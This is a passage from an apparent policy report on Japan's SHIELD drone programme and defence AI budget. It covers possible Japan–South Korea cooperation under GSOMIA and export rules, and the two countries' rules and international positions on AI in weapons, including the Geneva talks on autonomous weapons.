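|---|---|---|
| Modular drone | Ground | Short-range reconnaissance by live video |
| Small attack drone, type I | Ground | Attack vehicles at short range |
| Small attack drone, type II | Ground | Attack ships at medium range |
| Small attack drone, type III | Ground | Attack ships at long range |
| Ship-launched drone | Maritime | Attack ships |
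| Small ship-based drone | Maritime | Watch the sea and attack ships |
| Anti-ship drone | Air | Attack ships at long range |
| Radar-site drone | Air | Defend radar stations against drones and other threats from the air |
| Small surface vessel | Ground and Maritime | Attack ships |
| Small underwater vehicle | Ground | Gather intelligence on ships |

If a hostile fleet were heading for one of Japan's remote islands, satellites and long-range drones would look for it first. The 2026 budget includes five reconnaissance drones for detecting warships early and from far away, as well as the four MQ-9Bs. The ministry pays for these separately from SHIELD.

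Next, the Self-Defense Forces would fire stand-off missiles from beyond the range of the fleet's air defences. Koizumi told reporters in December 2025 that these would reduce the number of ships while they were still far away, according to Japan's Ministry of Defense. The forces would then send large numbers of unmanned craft against the ships that got close to the islands. SHIELD's own scouts would track those ships, and six of its ten types could attack them from the air or the surface. Type I drones would deal with any vehicles that came ashore.

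Some of the drones would be useful even if they never hit anything, because a ship that fires an expensive missile at a cheap drone has one fewer missile for later attacks. In the 2027 request, the ministry wrote of "absorbing" an opponent's attacks with unmanned craft.

Coordinating these systems is the hardest and least developed part. The ministry has set aside about ¥2.3 billion to test controlling different kinds of unmanned craft at the same time. It also calls a working communications network a prerequisite for SHIELD. An enemy will try to jam that network, so the ministry wants front-line equipment to carry AI that keeps working when a link fails. Drones can also interfere with each other's radio signals, increasingly so as their number grows, so the ministry wants software that assigns frequencies automatically.

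The trial and the drone purchases are in the same year's budget, so the drones will probably arrive before the system that is supposed to coordinate them. Until that system is ready, separate teams could use the drones, but not as the coordinated defence the ministry describes as SHIELD. The budget does not specify how closely a person would direct each attack, a subject the ministry's 2025 guidelines on responsible AI in defence equipment address.

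### What SHIELD costs and who makes it

The ministry budgeted ¥100.1 billion for SHIELD's craft in 2026, or about $640 million by The Strategist's conversion. That is slightly less than the ¥104.3 billion for one new frigate in the same budget. But SHIELD also depends on spending outside its own budget, above all the ¥973 billion the ministry set aside for stand-off missiles. For 2027, the ministry requested another ¥36 billion for the three types of small attack drone and gave no price for the ship-launched drone.

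The ministry says it learned from Ukraine, which has destroyed Russian warships and bombers with large numbers of cheap unmanned craft. This is good evidence that such weapons can sink ships, but weaker evidence that they can defend Japan, whose territory extends for about 3,000 kilometres and includes islands far from any large base. The ministry would have to store drones on the right islands beforehand or use longer-range models, which cost more. Ukraine also uses data from the front to update its drones quickly, which Japan cannot fully copy in peacetime.

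Japan buys some of its most capable unmanned aircraft from the United States. Besides the MQ-9B, it has chosen the V-BAT for its new patrol vessels and was considering it for frigates, according to Naval News' *Japan Approves Record Defense Budget for Fiscal Year 2026*. The American company Shield AI, whose name is unrelated to Japan's SHIELD programme, makes the V-BAT. The 2025 budget included ¥4 billion for six V-BAT systems.

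The ministry wants cheap drones to be mass-produced in Japan, AP reported in Newsday. On 12 May 2026 it announced its choice for the type I attack drone. This was the first SHIELD selection recorded by Bell, a columnist for Australian Defence Magazine. The Japanese company Terra Drone is supplying 300 modular drones for training, according to Janes' *Japan's FY 2027 defence budget request targets AI, unmanned, stand-off capabilities* (2026).

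Terra Drone also won a tender in August to supply the Maritime Self-Defense Force with interceptors, drones that destroy other drones (Bell, *Terra Drone wins Japanese drone contract*, 2026). This is probably the mass-production deal for 3D-printed interceptors that Chavez described two days after the company's announcement (*Japan approves mass production of 3D-printed interceptor drones*, 2026). The procurement agency expects to install interceptors near radar sites, bases and ships by 2027 (Chavez, *Japan joins the global craze to field interceptor drones*, 2026).

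### The 2024 policy on AI

In July 2024 Japan's defence ministry published its first basic policy on using AI. The ministry named seven fields for AI use, which it has kept in its budgets since. It also acknowledged that AI can make mistakes and reproduce bias, and it treated AI as a support for human judgement rather than a replacement. Such errors are a particular worry in defence because AI learns from examples, and there are few examples of the emergency Japan is preparing for.

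The table gives one project for each field, from the 2026 budget or the 2027 request.

| Field | Example | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting and identifying targets | Software that analyses images from ships' cameras | Not fixed (2027) |
| Collecting and analysing intelligence | Automatic analysis of social media and other public information | ¥4.5 billion (2026) |
| Command and control | Decision support for the joint headquarters | Not fixed (2027) |
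| Logistics | Forecasting which supplies units will need | ¥1.6 billion (2026) |
| Unmanned systems | An off-road vehicle that works with drones | ¥4.1 billion (2026) |
| Cybersecurity | Decision support during cyberattacks | ¥3.9 billion (2026) |
| Office work | A system for managing secret information | Not fixed (2027) |

The projects the ministry listed under AI for 2026 add up to about ¥24 billion, or 0.3% of new defence contracts. The true figure is higher, because AI also needs computers and data that the ministry counts elsewhere. For example, the same budget includes ¥68 billion for a cloud system that all branches of the Self-Defense Forces would share.

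The most ambitious project is the software for the joint headquarters. It would combine data from many sources, show commanders the current situation and help them select targets. The ministry wants to use existing foreign technology to get the software quickly while also developing Japanese technology, but it did not name a supplier. In Washington on 15 January, two weeks before he met Ahn in Yokosuka, Koizumi received a briefing on the American forces' use of AI, according to *Japan-U.S. Defense Ministerial Meeting (Summary)* (Japan's Ministry of Defense, January 2026).

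### What is in use and what is still research

Japan's forces already have some ordinary reconnaissance drones. They acquired small multipurpose drones and an improved medium-range model in March 2025, and tested a drone for carrying supplies from shore to ship that July. Most of SHIELD is at the purchasing stage.

Military AI is harder to assess from outside because the budget documents mainly describe software that the ministry is still buying or developing. The easiest use to confirm is illustration, since many of the pictures in these documents are labelled as made by generative AI.

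Several of the more advanced projects are still research:

- A drone that would accompany the fighter Japan is developing with Britain and Italy. It would deceive and jam the enemy and make some decisions itself. The ministry requested ¥9.7 billion for it in 2027, twice the 2026 amount.
- Modules that would let unmanned underwater vehicles search for and attack submarines and ships, or launch stand-off missiles.
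- A small quantum sensor, light enough for a drone, that would detect submarines by measuring magnetic fields.
- A satellite that would use AI to combine data from other satellites and exchange it directly with weapons.

To defend against drones, Japan's defence ministry is buying interceptors and equipment to protect its bases, and it wants ¥4.7 billion to test a laser for ships. It has also proposed a trial of microwave weapons, which damage a drone's electronics and might stop many drones at once.

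### Where Japan's needs meet South Korea's

Officials have said little about what South Korea and Japan could usefully do together, and Ahn and Koizumi named only broad fields. On 30 May the Japanese and American defence ministers listed South Korea among the partners with which they wanted "concrete outcomes", but mentioned no drone or AI project with it, according to *Japan-U.S. Defense Ministerial Meeting (Summary)* (Japan's Ministry of Defense, May 2026). Any more specific proposals for cooperation are inferred from what South Korea and Japan are buying.

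SHIELD is a poor candidate for joint work. Japan is building it to counter ships, and The Strategist describes Japan's wider push into autonomous systems as a response to China's own push. South Korea's most urgent problem is its land border with North Korea, and its government has been reluctant to direct military cooperation at China. The drones that will accompany fighter jets are also poor candidates, because each country is designing its own for a different aircraft.

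Countering drones looks like a better subject for cooperation. South Korea worries about the North's growing drone fleet, and Japan needs to protect its radar stations and bases, so both need cheap ways to detect and stop small aircraft. They could compare tests of interceptors, or share recordings of foreign drones to train recognition software, without revealing much about how they would fight a war.

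Both countries also want to watch more sea with fewer people. Japan has a growing reason to do so on its Pacific side, where Chinese aircraft carriers made five trips in 2025, up from two in 2022. By the ministry's count, their aircraft took off and landed about 1,460 times in 2025, up from 320 in 2022. Japan is testing small unmanned surveillance vessels and plans others for its coast guard, as The Yomiuri Shimbun reported in *Unmanned vessels to be developed for Japan Coast Guard* (2026). South Korea is designing an unmanned reconnaissance boat and has its own large surveillance drone.

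Much of what Japan and South Korea monitor is in different places, and a shared surveillance picture of the Sea of Japan would include the islets that both claim. Search and rescue would be an easier place to start. The two navies could use unmanned craft to look for the simulated vessel in their next search-and-rescue exercise (SAREX), which both publics already accept. This would test whether they can exchange positions and images.

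Finding submarines is a stronger military need, since North Korea's submarines concern both countries. Japan's underwater modules and magnetic sensor are at an early enough stage for a partner to influence them. But navies guard submarine data because it shows what they can and cannot hear. After the radar dispute, the two countries are unlikely to begin by working together on submarine detection.

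Software for supplies and maintenance would be much less sensitive. Japan is forecasting demand for supplies, and South Korea is testing software that predicts how long equipment will last. Officials could compare methods and error rates without exchanging operational data.

Japan and South Korea's most valuable shared interest may be in drone parts made outside China. China's export ban threatens Japan's supply, and South Korea does not make enough drone parts of its own. Lee and Takaichi discussed supply chains in Nara, and Japan and the United States have agreed to cooperate on critical minerals for defence, but neither Seoul nor Tokyo appears to have proposed a joint supply of drone parts.

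Combined orders from two militaries could justify a factory for such parts when orders from one would not. But each government wants the factory at home. Japan's 2027 request includes a scheme for state-owned weapons plants run by private companies, and South Korea wants domestic parts in its military drones. To gain from a larger market, each country would have to let the other make something it needs.

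## What would the two countries need in order to share or build such systems together?

South Korea and Japan can already exchange secret military data under GSOMIA, their 2016 agreement on protecting such data. They lack the agreement Japan requires before it sells finished weapons to another country. Most of the possible steps between exchanging data and selling finished weapons are legal but have not been tried.

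| Step | What it requires | Do South Korea and Japan have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange views | No special agreement | Yes; talks are under way |
| Share secret data | An agreement to protect the data | Yes, GSOMIA |
| Do research together | Written terms on costs, results and later use, plus export licences | None announced |
| Build or trade unarmed equipment and parts | Export licences and, usually, Japan's consent to resale | Possible case by case; no project announced |
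| Develop and produce a weapon together | The same, plus approval by Japanese ministers | Possible case by case; no project announced |
| Sell a finished Japanese weapon | An equipment and technology transfer agreement | No |

The two defence ministries have had a general cooperation document as a basis for talks since April 2009, according to the *2020 Defence White Paper* (2020) from South Korea's Ministry of National Defense. Documents of this kind set out principles and possible fields of cooperation, such as military information, logistics and the defence industry, but leave the terms of any particular project to later negotiations.

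### What GSOMIA protects

GSOMIA covers defence secrets that one government gives the other. The text, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as *Agreement on the Protection of Classified Military Information*, applies to speech, documents, images, electronic data, equipment and technology. It matches the two countries' secrecy grades at only two levels, "secret" and "confidential", and leaves out South Korea's highest grade.

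The government that receives a secret must:

- keep it from every third country, including the United States, unless the sender agrees in writing;
- use it only for the purpose for which the sender provided it;
- show it only to people who have security clearance and need it for their work;
- encrypt it before sending it electronically;
- inspect the premises of any contractor that stores it;
- return or destroy it when the work is finished.

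GSOMIA, the two countries' military information agreement, does not require either government to share anything. It was in force throughout the radar dispute, and South Korea could still refuse to disclose its radar's specifications.

These rules are better suited to documents than to AI. If Japan gave South Korea sonar recordings to help the South Korean navy follow one submarine, South Korean engineers would need Japan's written approval to train recognition software on them. Even with approval, the software might retain traces of the recordings. GSOMIA does not settle whether such software would itself be secret, or whether South Korea would have to delete it along with the recordings. The two ministries could answer these questions without negotiating a new treaty, because GSOMIA allows them to make supplementary arrangements.

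### How GSOMIA nearly ended

The agreement renews automatically each November unless one side gives 90 days' notice. South Korea gave notice in 2019. That July, Japan had tightened controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. It then removed South Korea from its list of trusted export destinations, with effect from 28 August (Kansai University, 2019). Japan cited weaknesses in export control, while South Korea saw the measures as retaliation for the forced labour rulings.

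South Korea announced on 22 August that it would end GSOMIA, just before the deadline for notice. The United States objected publicly because it wanted its two allies to share intelligence on North Korea. On 22 November, hours before the agreement was due to lapse, South Korea suspended its notice but reserved the right to revive it at any time.

The two countries therefore spent more than three years exchanging secrets under an agreement of doubtful status. Yang wrote in *Korea-Japan Summit... Tense Anticipation Over GSOMIA Normalization* that even a successful summit would leave much to fix, and that the agreement's one-year term gave information sharing no continuity. President Yoon met Prime Minister Kishida in Tokyo on 16 March 2023, and five days later South Korea formally withdrew its notice of termination. By July, each country had put the other back on its list of trusted export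 destinations.

The one-year term remains, so each August either government can threaten to leave. Koizumi visited the Yasukuni Shrine about ten days before the 2026 deadline, but South Korea does not appear to have threatened to leave.

### Missile warnings and the American role

If GSOMIA had ended, South Korea and Japan could still have shared secrets about North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes through the United States, under a three-way arrangement from 2014. The United States has its own agreement on protecting secrets with each country.

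The United States is also central to the two countries' most advanced data sharing. On 19 December 2023 the three governments announced that they had fully activated a system for sharing North Korean missile warnings in real time, according to the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Japan-United States-Republic of Korea Trilateral Ministerial Joint Press Statement* (2023). They share the launch site, flight path and point of impact around the clock. Before that, the United States had given such information to each ally separately, as Soo-hyang Choi reported in *Explainer-US, Asian allies launch system to track North Korea missiles in real-time*. US Indo-Pacific Command, which directs American forces in the region, led the work on the shared platform, according to Defense One's *Missile-defense platform shows warming relations between Japan, S. Korea* (2023).

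Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told Choi that a permanent system would better withstand political change in South Korea or Japan. So far he seems to have been right, because the sharing has continued after all three leaders who planned it left office.

Missile warnings are unusually easy to share because both countries want the same few facts about the same opponent, and those facts reveal little about the sensors that collected them. Drone video or sonar recordings reveal much more. The two countries would also have to choose between asking the United States to run another network and building one themselves, which they have never done for real-time data.

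### The missing agreement on equipment

An equipment and technology transfer agreement sets the terms on which one country may use and pass on what it receives from another. Japan requires recipients to use the equipment consistently with the UN Charter. Japan had such agreements with 17 countries in April 2026, according to its Cabinet Secretariat's *Review of the Three Principles on Transfer of Defense Equipment and Technology* (2026). Pajon (2026), in *Japan's Defense Industry Goes Global*, counts 18 in July, after Canada was added. South Korea is on neither list, and neither government appears to have announced an agreement between the two countries since.

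At the end of 2020, South Korea had defence-industry cooperation agreements with 39 countries, but not with Japan, according to the South Korean Ministry of National Defense. Eleven of those countries are also on Japan's list, including the United States, Britain and Canada. On 25 February 2026, Canada and South Korea also signed an agreement on exchanging and protecting military secrets, according to the American Society of International Law. Canada now has closer formal ties to the arms industries of South Korea and Japan than the two countries have to each other's.

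A transfer agreement should not be difficult to draft, since Japan already has them with countries as different as Sweden, Mongolia and the United Arab Emirates. Public opinion in South Korea is the more likely obstacle, as it has been for the supply agreement (ACSA). The equipment talks Koizumi announced in June would be the natural place to start, but he did not mention a transfer agreement.

### What Japan's new export rules allow

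Japan exported almost no weapons for decades. In 1967 Prime Minister Eisaku Sato ruled out sales to communist states, countries under UN sanctions and countries involved in armed conflict, and in 1976 Takeo Miki's government extended the ban to all countries. Pajon describes how Shinzo Abe's government replaced the ban with case-by-case approval in 2014. Even then, Japan could generally export finished products only for rescue, transport, early warning, surveillance or minesweeping.

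Takaichi's government abolished these five categories on 21 April 2026. The rules now depend mainly on whether a finished product is a weapon, meaning something intended to kill or wound people or destroy objects in combat. Under the *Implementation Guidelines for the Three Principles* (Japan's National Security Council, 2026), unarmed products can go to any country that cooperates with Japan on security, but finished weapons can normally go only to countries that have signed a transfer agreement.

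The following table applies the old and new rules to South Korea, assuming Japan regards it as a country that cooperates on security. "Possible" means Japan may approve the export after examining it.

| Japanese export to South Korea | Before 21 April 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed surveillance drone | Possible | Possible |
| Unarmed jamming equipment | Not allowed | Possible |
| Drone parts | Possible | Possible |
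| Finished attack drone | Not allowed | Only with a transfer agreement |
| Weapon that the two countries developed together | Possible | Possible |

The immediate change for South Korea is small. It still cannot buy the attack drones in SHIELD, Japan's coastal defence project, or Japan's interceptor drones, which probably count as weapons because they destroy objects. But South Korea now has a new reason to sign a transfer agreement, because Japan could then sell it almost anything.

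Drone parts are the easiest case because they require no transfer agreement, and Japan can relax its usual demand for a say over resale when its companies supply parts to a foreign production chain. Jointly supplying motors and batteries made outside China would face fewer legal obstacles than jointly building any drone.

South Korea and Japan could also begin a joint development project, even on a weapon, without the general transfer agreement they lack. The guidelines exempt a partner in joint development or production from the treaty requirement, and they count joint research and feasibility studies as part of such work. The two countries would still need something in writing, because the *Three Principles on Transfer of Defense Equipment and Technology* (Japan's National Security Council, 2026) in principle require the recipient's government to promise to ask Japan before using the equipment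 for another purpose or passing it on.

Being a partner would also be safer for South Korea than being a customer. Japan will not send finished weapons to a country where fighting is under way, except in special circumstances, so in a war with North Korea, South Korea could not be sure of receiving more of a weapon it had bought from Japan. The restriction does not apply to a partner receiving a jointly developed weapon.

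Ministers on Japan's National Security Council examine weapons exports, and the government must notify parliament when they approve one. Japan may also inspect the equipment after delivery, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's *Revision of the Defense Equipment and Technology Transfer System* (2026). That is a reasonable condition for a seller to set, but having Japanese officials inspect weapons on a South Korean base would help opponents of military ties.

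### South Korea's controls and the rivalry over exports

South Korean companies also need their government's permission to export military goods or technology. According to South Korea's Ministry of National Defense (2023), in 1996 the country joined the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional weapons and goods with both civilian and military uses, and in 2001 it joined the Missile Technology Control Regime. Japan belongs to both.

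The missile regime also covers unmanned aircraft, because a large one could carry a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. Members apply its rules voluntarily and are strictest about aircraft that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. This would not affect small drones, but it could complicate trade in a large combat drone.

South Korea also tightened its law on defence technology leaks with an amendment in December 2020, which requires the head of the procurement agency or the investigating authorities to look into any leak they learn of. Engineers from the two countries would need clear permission before comparing designs, even at an early stage.

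Companies may be more reluctant than officials to cooperate, since a South Korean drone maker has little reason to teach a Japanese company how to compete with it. *Japan's arms export revival sets up showdown with Korea* points out that Japan can now sell weapons to the United Arab Emirates, the Philippines, Australia and Malaysia, all among South Korea's largest arms customers. Kim Joon-seok (2026) reported in *Is It Korea’s Battle-Tested Edge or Japan’s Technology?* that South Korean arms makers in Southeast Asia were increasingly uneasy.

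The counterargument is cost. *Understanding the Relaxation of Japan’s Defence Export Rules*, from the London think tank RUSI, argues that middle powers can afford the best technology only if they pool some of their research spending. Japan is already doing this to build a fighter jet with Britain and Italy, which have arms industries of their own.

Exports would still cause friction in a joint project. Poland is one of South Korean companies' best customers and has bought tanks, howitzers and aircraft from them, but it has no transfer agreement with Japan. If South Korea and Japan developed an attack drone together, Japan could not normally export it to Poland, and South Korea would probably need Japan's consent to do so.

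### A hypothetical example: one drone and two navies

Suppose that a ship is sinking between Jeju and Japan's Goto Islands, where the two navies held their rescue exercise in June. A Japanese unmanned aircraft is nearby, and Japan offers to send its video to both navies. No such arrangement exists. The search might go like this:

1. The aircraft sends video to its control station in Japan, with the time and the camera's position attached to each picture.
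2. Software at the station marks anything that looks like a raft or a person in the water, and an operator checks each mark.
3. The station sends the useful pictures and coordinates to both navies.
4. The navies agree which ship is closer, and that ship goes.

Japan would not need to share secrets for this. It could make the video less sharp to hide how good the camera is, and engineers could train the software on ordinary pictures of boats and rafts. The navies would need a common video format, a radio or internet link and a shared way of giving positions. If the software mistook a wave for a raft, a ship would lose some time.

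An hour later, the camera picks up a periscope, and the same aircraft is now tracking a submarine. This changes nearly everything about the arrangement. Video is useless once the submarine dives, so the aircraft would have to drop sonobuoys, floating microphones that listen for engines and propellers. The software would identify the submarine by comparing these recordings with a library of recordings of known submarines, and both the new recordings and the library would be secret.

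The two navies would also have to make sure that the submarine was not one of their own. This would be difficult because neither would want to tell the other where its submarines are. They could instead agree that each would check the submarine's position privately and answer only yes or no.

| | Finding the ship | Tracking the submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Video, time, coordinates | Sonar recordings, exact track, sensor settings |
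| Software | Recognises rafts and people | Identifies submarines from secret recordings |
| Link | Ordinary radio or internet | Encrypted and approved for secrets |
| People with access | Rescue crews and coordinators | Cleared staff who need it |
| Agreement | No new one | GSOMIA, plus detailed technical arrangements |
| Main obstacle | Different equipment | Willingness to reveal secrets |

GSOMIA would be enough for Japan to send the submarine data if it wanted to. South Korea would need Japan's written approval to pass the data to the American navy, even though the Americans would probably be hunting the same submarine. If Japan had supplied the data only for tracking, South Korea would also need approval before using it to aim a torpedo.

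If Japan gave South Korea the identification software itself, it would have to examine this as a transfer of military technology. It would probably not need a transfer agreement, because software that only identifies submarines is not a weapon.

### How Japan and Australia got further

Japan and Australia have taken all the steps in order. They signed an agreement on protecting secrets in 2012 and one on transferring equipment and technology in 2014. The transfer agreement did not bring quick results. In 2016 Australia chose a French company over Mitsubishi Heavy Industries to build 12 submarines, which Pajon attributes partly to Japan's inexperience in selling arms.

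The two governments kept working together, at first on smaller projects. In June 2023 they signed a framework for joint defence research, and in January 2024 they announced the first project under it, on underwater communications for robotic and autonomous systems. This matters because radio waves hardly travel through seawater, and unmanned vehicles from two navies cannot work together if they cannot exchange messages.

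The largest deal involves crewed ships. On 18 April 2026 Australia agreed to take three upgraded Mogami-class frigates from Japan and to produce eight more jointly, according to PBS's *Japan lifts ban on lethal weapons exports*. Japan relaxed its export rules three days later, but it could already make this deal because it treated the frigate as a joint development project. The same exception would be open to South Korea.

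Australia was an easier partner for Japan. It has no territorial dispute with Japan, and its public is less wary of Japanese forces. It was also looking for a foreign frigate, whereas South Korea builds its own warships and had offered Australia a competing design. Australia and Japan signed an agreement on equipment about two years after their agreement on protecting secrets. South Korea and Japan signed their secrets agreement, GSOMIA, ten years ago and do not yet have one on equipment.

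## What rules govern AI in the weapons of the two countries?

Ahn and Koizumi included no rules on military AI in the Yokosuka statement. They did not mention human control over weapons or exclude any kind of weapon from their officials' talks. The limits on what South Korea and Japan may build come from the laws of war and from each country's own rules. Both governments have also endorsed several legally non-binding international texts on military AI.

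South Korea and Japan have both joined the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, so the laws of war apply to them in much the same way. Under Article 36 of the protocol, a government that develops or buys a new weapon must determine whether international law would forbid its use. In an attack, commanders must distinguish military targets from civilians and do everything feasible to verify what they are attacking. They must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. These duties apply whatever weapon a commander uses, but the protocol does not specify how much of the checking a machine may do.

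### How Japan reviews weapons that use AI

Nakatani, then Japan's defence minister, announced a guideline on AI in defence equipment on 6 June 2025, according to *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani on Friday, June 6, 2025* (Japan's Ministry of Defense, 2025). The guideline was meant to manage the risks of AI and to tell companies in advance what the ministry would expect of them.

The full text, *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* (Japan's Ministry of Defense, 2025), covers equipment that uses machine learning, mainly at the prototype stage. Officials vet a project in up to three steps:

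1. **Risk class.** They ask whether the AI's output affects any function that can destroy something. If it does not, the project is low-risk and the office running it mostly checks its own work.
2. **Legal and policy review.** Any other project goes before a meeting that includes legal experts, before work begins. If the project fails, the ministry cancels it.
3. **Technical review.** A project that passes the legal and policy review is high-risk. AI specialists from within the ministry examine it before it starts, before design approval, before testing and before operational use. They can consult outside experts.

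The ministry's illustrated summary, *Responsible AI Application Guideline* (2025), includes carrying supplies, carrying patients and destroying enemy vehicles among its example uses of unmanned ground vehicles. Software that steers a supply vehicle would probably be low-risk, while software that helps an armed vehicle choose what to shoot would need both reviews.

In the legal and policy review, officials check whether the weapon could be used lawfully, for example whether its design allows it to attack only military targets and includes precautions to protect civilians. They also check that it is not a lethal autonomous weapon that operates "completely without human involvement". People must be able to exercise an appropriate level of judgement over it, within a responsible chain of command.

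In the technical review, reviewers check whether the prototype can keep to those conditions in practice. They look at the division of work between operator and machine, bias in the training data, records that would let someone check the design later, reliability under realistic conditions, and safeguards against failure. The guideline prescribes cancellation only for projects that fail the legal and policy review. If a prototype fails the technical review, the ministry would presumably tell the engineers to fix it, but it has not committed to stopping the project.

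The larger gap is that the guideline covers research and development, but not purchases of finished equipment or how units use it. Article 36 still requires Japan to check the legality of any weapon it buys, but the ministry's technical review would not automatically apply to American drones or foreign software for the joint headquarters.

Older projects may also get lighter treatment. Japan's work on military AI began in the mid-2010s, according to Yamaguchi (2026), and the ministry decides case by case how to apply the guideline to projects that started before June 2025.

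The Japan Times pointed to two further weaknesses. The officials who screen the projects belong to the ministry that wants the equipment, and they depend on companies to disclose data that may be commercially valuable.

### Japan's position on lethal autonomous weapons

In a paper submitted to the United Nations in May 2024, Japan committed not to develop or operate weapons that international or domestic law forbids it to use. Japan says no country should be allowed to develop or use lethal autonomous weapons that operate without any human involvement.

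The scope of the Japanese ministry's ban depends heavily on the word "completely". The Asia Business Daily's *Japan Announces First 'AI Weapons Guidelines'* (2025) described the ban more broadly than the ministry did, as covering weapons in which AI selects and engages targets without human intervention. Suppose a soldier launches an attack drone towards a stretch of sea, and the drone then picks out a ship and hits it. Many people would call this a lethal autonomous weapon because no person chose the ship. But a person chose the area and the moment of launch, and Japanese officials could argue that this was human involvement. They would still have to show that it amounted to an "appropriate" level of judgement, a term the guideline does not define.

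The ban is also a policy, so the ministry can change it without going to parliament. The ministry describes the guideline as a living document and has said it will consider revising this requirement if international discussions produce ideas it wants to adopt.

### South Korea's exemption for defence

South Korea's general law on AI, the AI Basic Act, expressly exempts AI for national defence or security, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* explains. The act came into force on 22 January 2026, eight days before the Yokosuka meeting. It puts extra duties on companies whose AI could seriously affect people, in fields such as healthcare and energy.

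The exemption applies only to AI developed and used solely for those purposes. A targeting program written for the air force would be exempt, but selling a commercial model to the army would not exempt it if the company also sold it to hospitals. This matters because the defence ministry wants to adopt more commercial AI, although the act's requirements would do little to control how soldiers used it.

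APC (2025), an international network of civil society groups, listed the defence exemption among the main controversies over the act. Another was that the act does not prohibit any type of AI. Removing the exemption would therefore not have banned lethal autonomous weapons, though it might have given the public some information about military systems.

South Korean lawmakers are trying to fill the gap with a separate law. On 27 January 2026, three days before Ahn met Koizumi, 33 members of the ruling party and the largest opposition party submitted a bill on defence AI, seeking a national strategy for developing it and a legal framework, according to MLex's *Law to govern AI in defense sector proposed in South Korea* (2026). IANS's *South Korea* (2026) names Yu Yong-weon of the opposition and Boo Seung-chan of the ruling party as the lead sponsors, and describes the bill as a way to promote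 AI in defence research.

The government supports the bill. South Korea's national AI strategy committee promised in September to help get it passed and put into effect quickly, as Park Jong-jin (2026) reported in *National AI Committee to Deliver Results on AI Security and Defence AI*. On 7 October the defence ministry told parliament that it wanted the law enacted by year-end, to make military AI safe and reliable, according to Financial News. The ministry had also set up a defence AI planning bureau and an assistant minister's post to coordinate the buying and running of such systems.

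A weapon could be "safe and reliable" without being under human control, because it could hit the targets it was designed to hit every time without anyone approving them. South Korea does not appear to have published a review procedure comparable to Japan's, or a rule on when its own ministry must cancel an AI weapon. The bill is an opportunity to introduce one. Until then, South Korea's clearest commitments on the subject are in the international texts it has endorsed.

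### The declarations that both countries support

The United States led the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Japan and South Korea both endorsed it, and 58 states had done so by December 2024. It sets out ten measures. For example, governments should carry out legal reviews, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, test systems throughout their lives and be able to switch off any that behave unexpectedly.

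South Korea has had a larger role than Japan in REAIM, the series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain that began in The Hague in 2023. It hosted the second summit in Seoul in September 2024 and co-hosted the third in A Coruña, Spain, on 4–5 February 2026, days after the Yokosuka meeting. The document from the Seoul summit set out principles on compliance with international law, meaningful human control and accountability, according to Spain's Foreign Ministry.

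*A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Foreign Ministry, 2026) lists 45 endorsing countries, including Japan and South Korea but not the United States or China. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, counted 40 a few weeks after the summit, so some governments evidently joined late.

| Text | Japan | South Korea | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |
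| Political declaration, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Led it | Not endorsed |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, 2024 | Endorsed | Endorsed as host | Endorsed | Not endorsed |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña, 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed as co-host | Not endorsed | Not endorsed |

Support has been shrinking. About 60 countries endorsed the Seoul document, as Joyce Lee reported in *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*. The 2026 text is also less ambitious than some experts wanted. RSIS found that governments had left out three of the five core recommendations from a commission set up to advise the REAIM process. RSIS was also unsure whether there would be a fourth summit.

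South Korea's and Japan's stated positions are thus closer to each other than either now is to that of their shared ally, the United States. The two countries have drawn little attention to this. Their foreign ministries met in Tokyo to discuss AI on the day the REAIM summit in A Coruña ended, but South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs did not include REAIM among the six international forums it listed for cooperation on AI governance.

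### Votes in New York and talks in Geneva

South Korea and Japan have both supported UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons and military AI, but these resolutions do not limit what any country may build. In December 2023 both countries voted for an Austrian resolution requesting a report from the Secretary-General on lethal autonomous weapons, which led to Japan's paper of May 2024. In December 2024 South Korea and the Netherlands sponsored a resolution on military AI more broadly. Japan voted for it, while North Korea and Russia voted against it.

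Talks that might produce limits on lethal autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. Governments have discussed them there since 2014 but still have not agreed on a definition. In 2019 they adopted eleven guiding principles, including that people remain responsible for what these weapons do. In 2023 Japan and South Korea joined the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and Poland in proposing draft articles based on existing humanitarian law.

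By the members' review conference in November 2026, many governments wanted to go further. Halfway through the week, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, 2026). One proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. But the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

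Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, described how the proposal was weakened. By Thursday evening, delegates had put its main parts in brackets and offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term few people in the room seemed to understand, and then an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text still referred to negotiations, prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to all three words, and they were removed by half past three.

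The members finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *No Agreement to Negotiate Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026) reports that government experts will keep drafting until 2028, and that the members left it to them to recommend whether the result should be legally binding. Løvold, who favours a treaty, concluded that governments serious about one would have to pursue it elsewhere. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) was not much more positive.

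The result suits Japan and South Korea in the short term because it requires nothing new of either. It could cause problems later if the pro-treaty governments do negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as they did for landmines in the 1990s and cluster munitions in the 2000s. Japan joined both of those treaties, while South Korea, facing North Korea across a land border, stayed out. The two countries could split in the same way over a treaty on autonomous weapons, and Japan might then be unable to build certain weapons with South Korea.

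### The argument over human control

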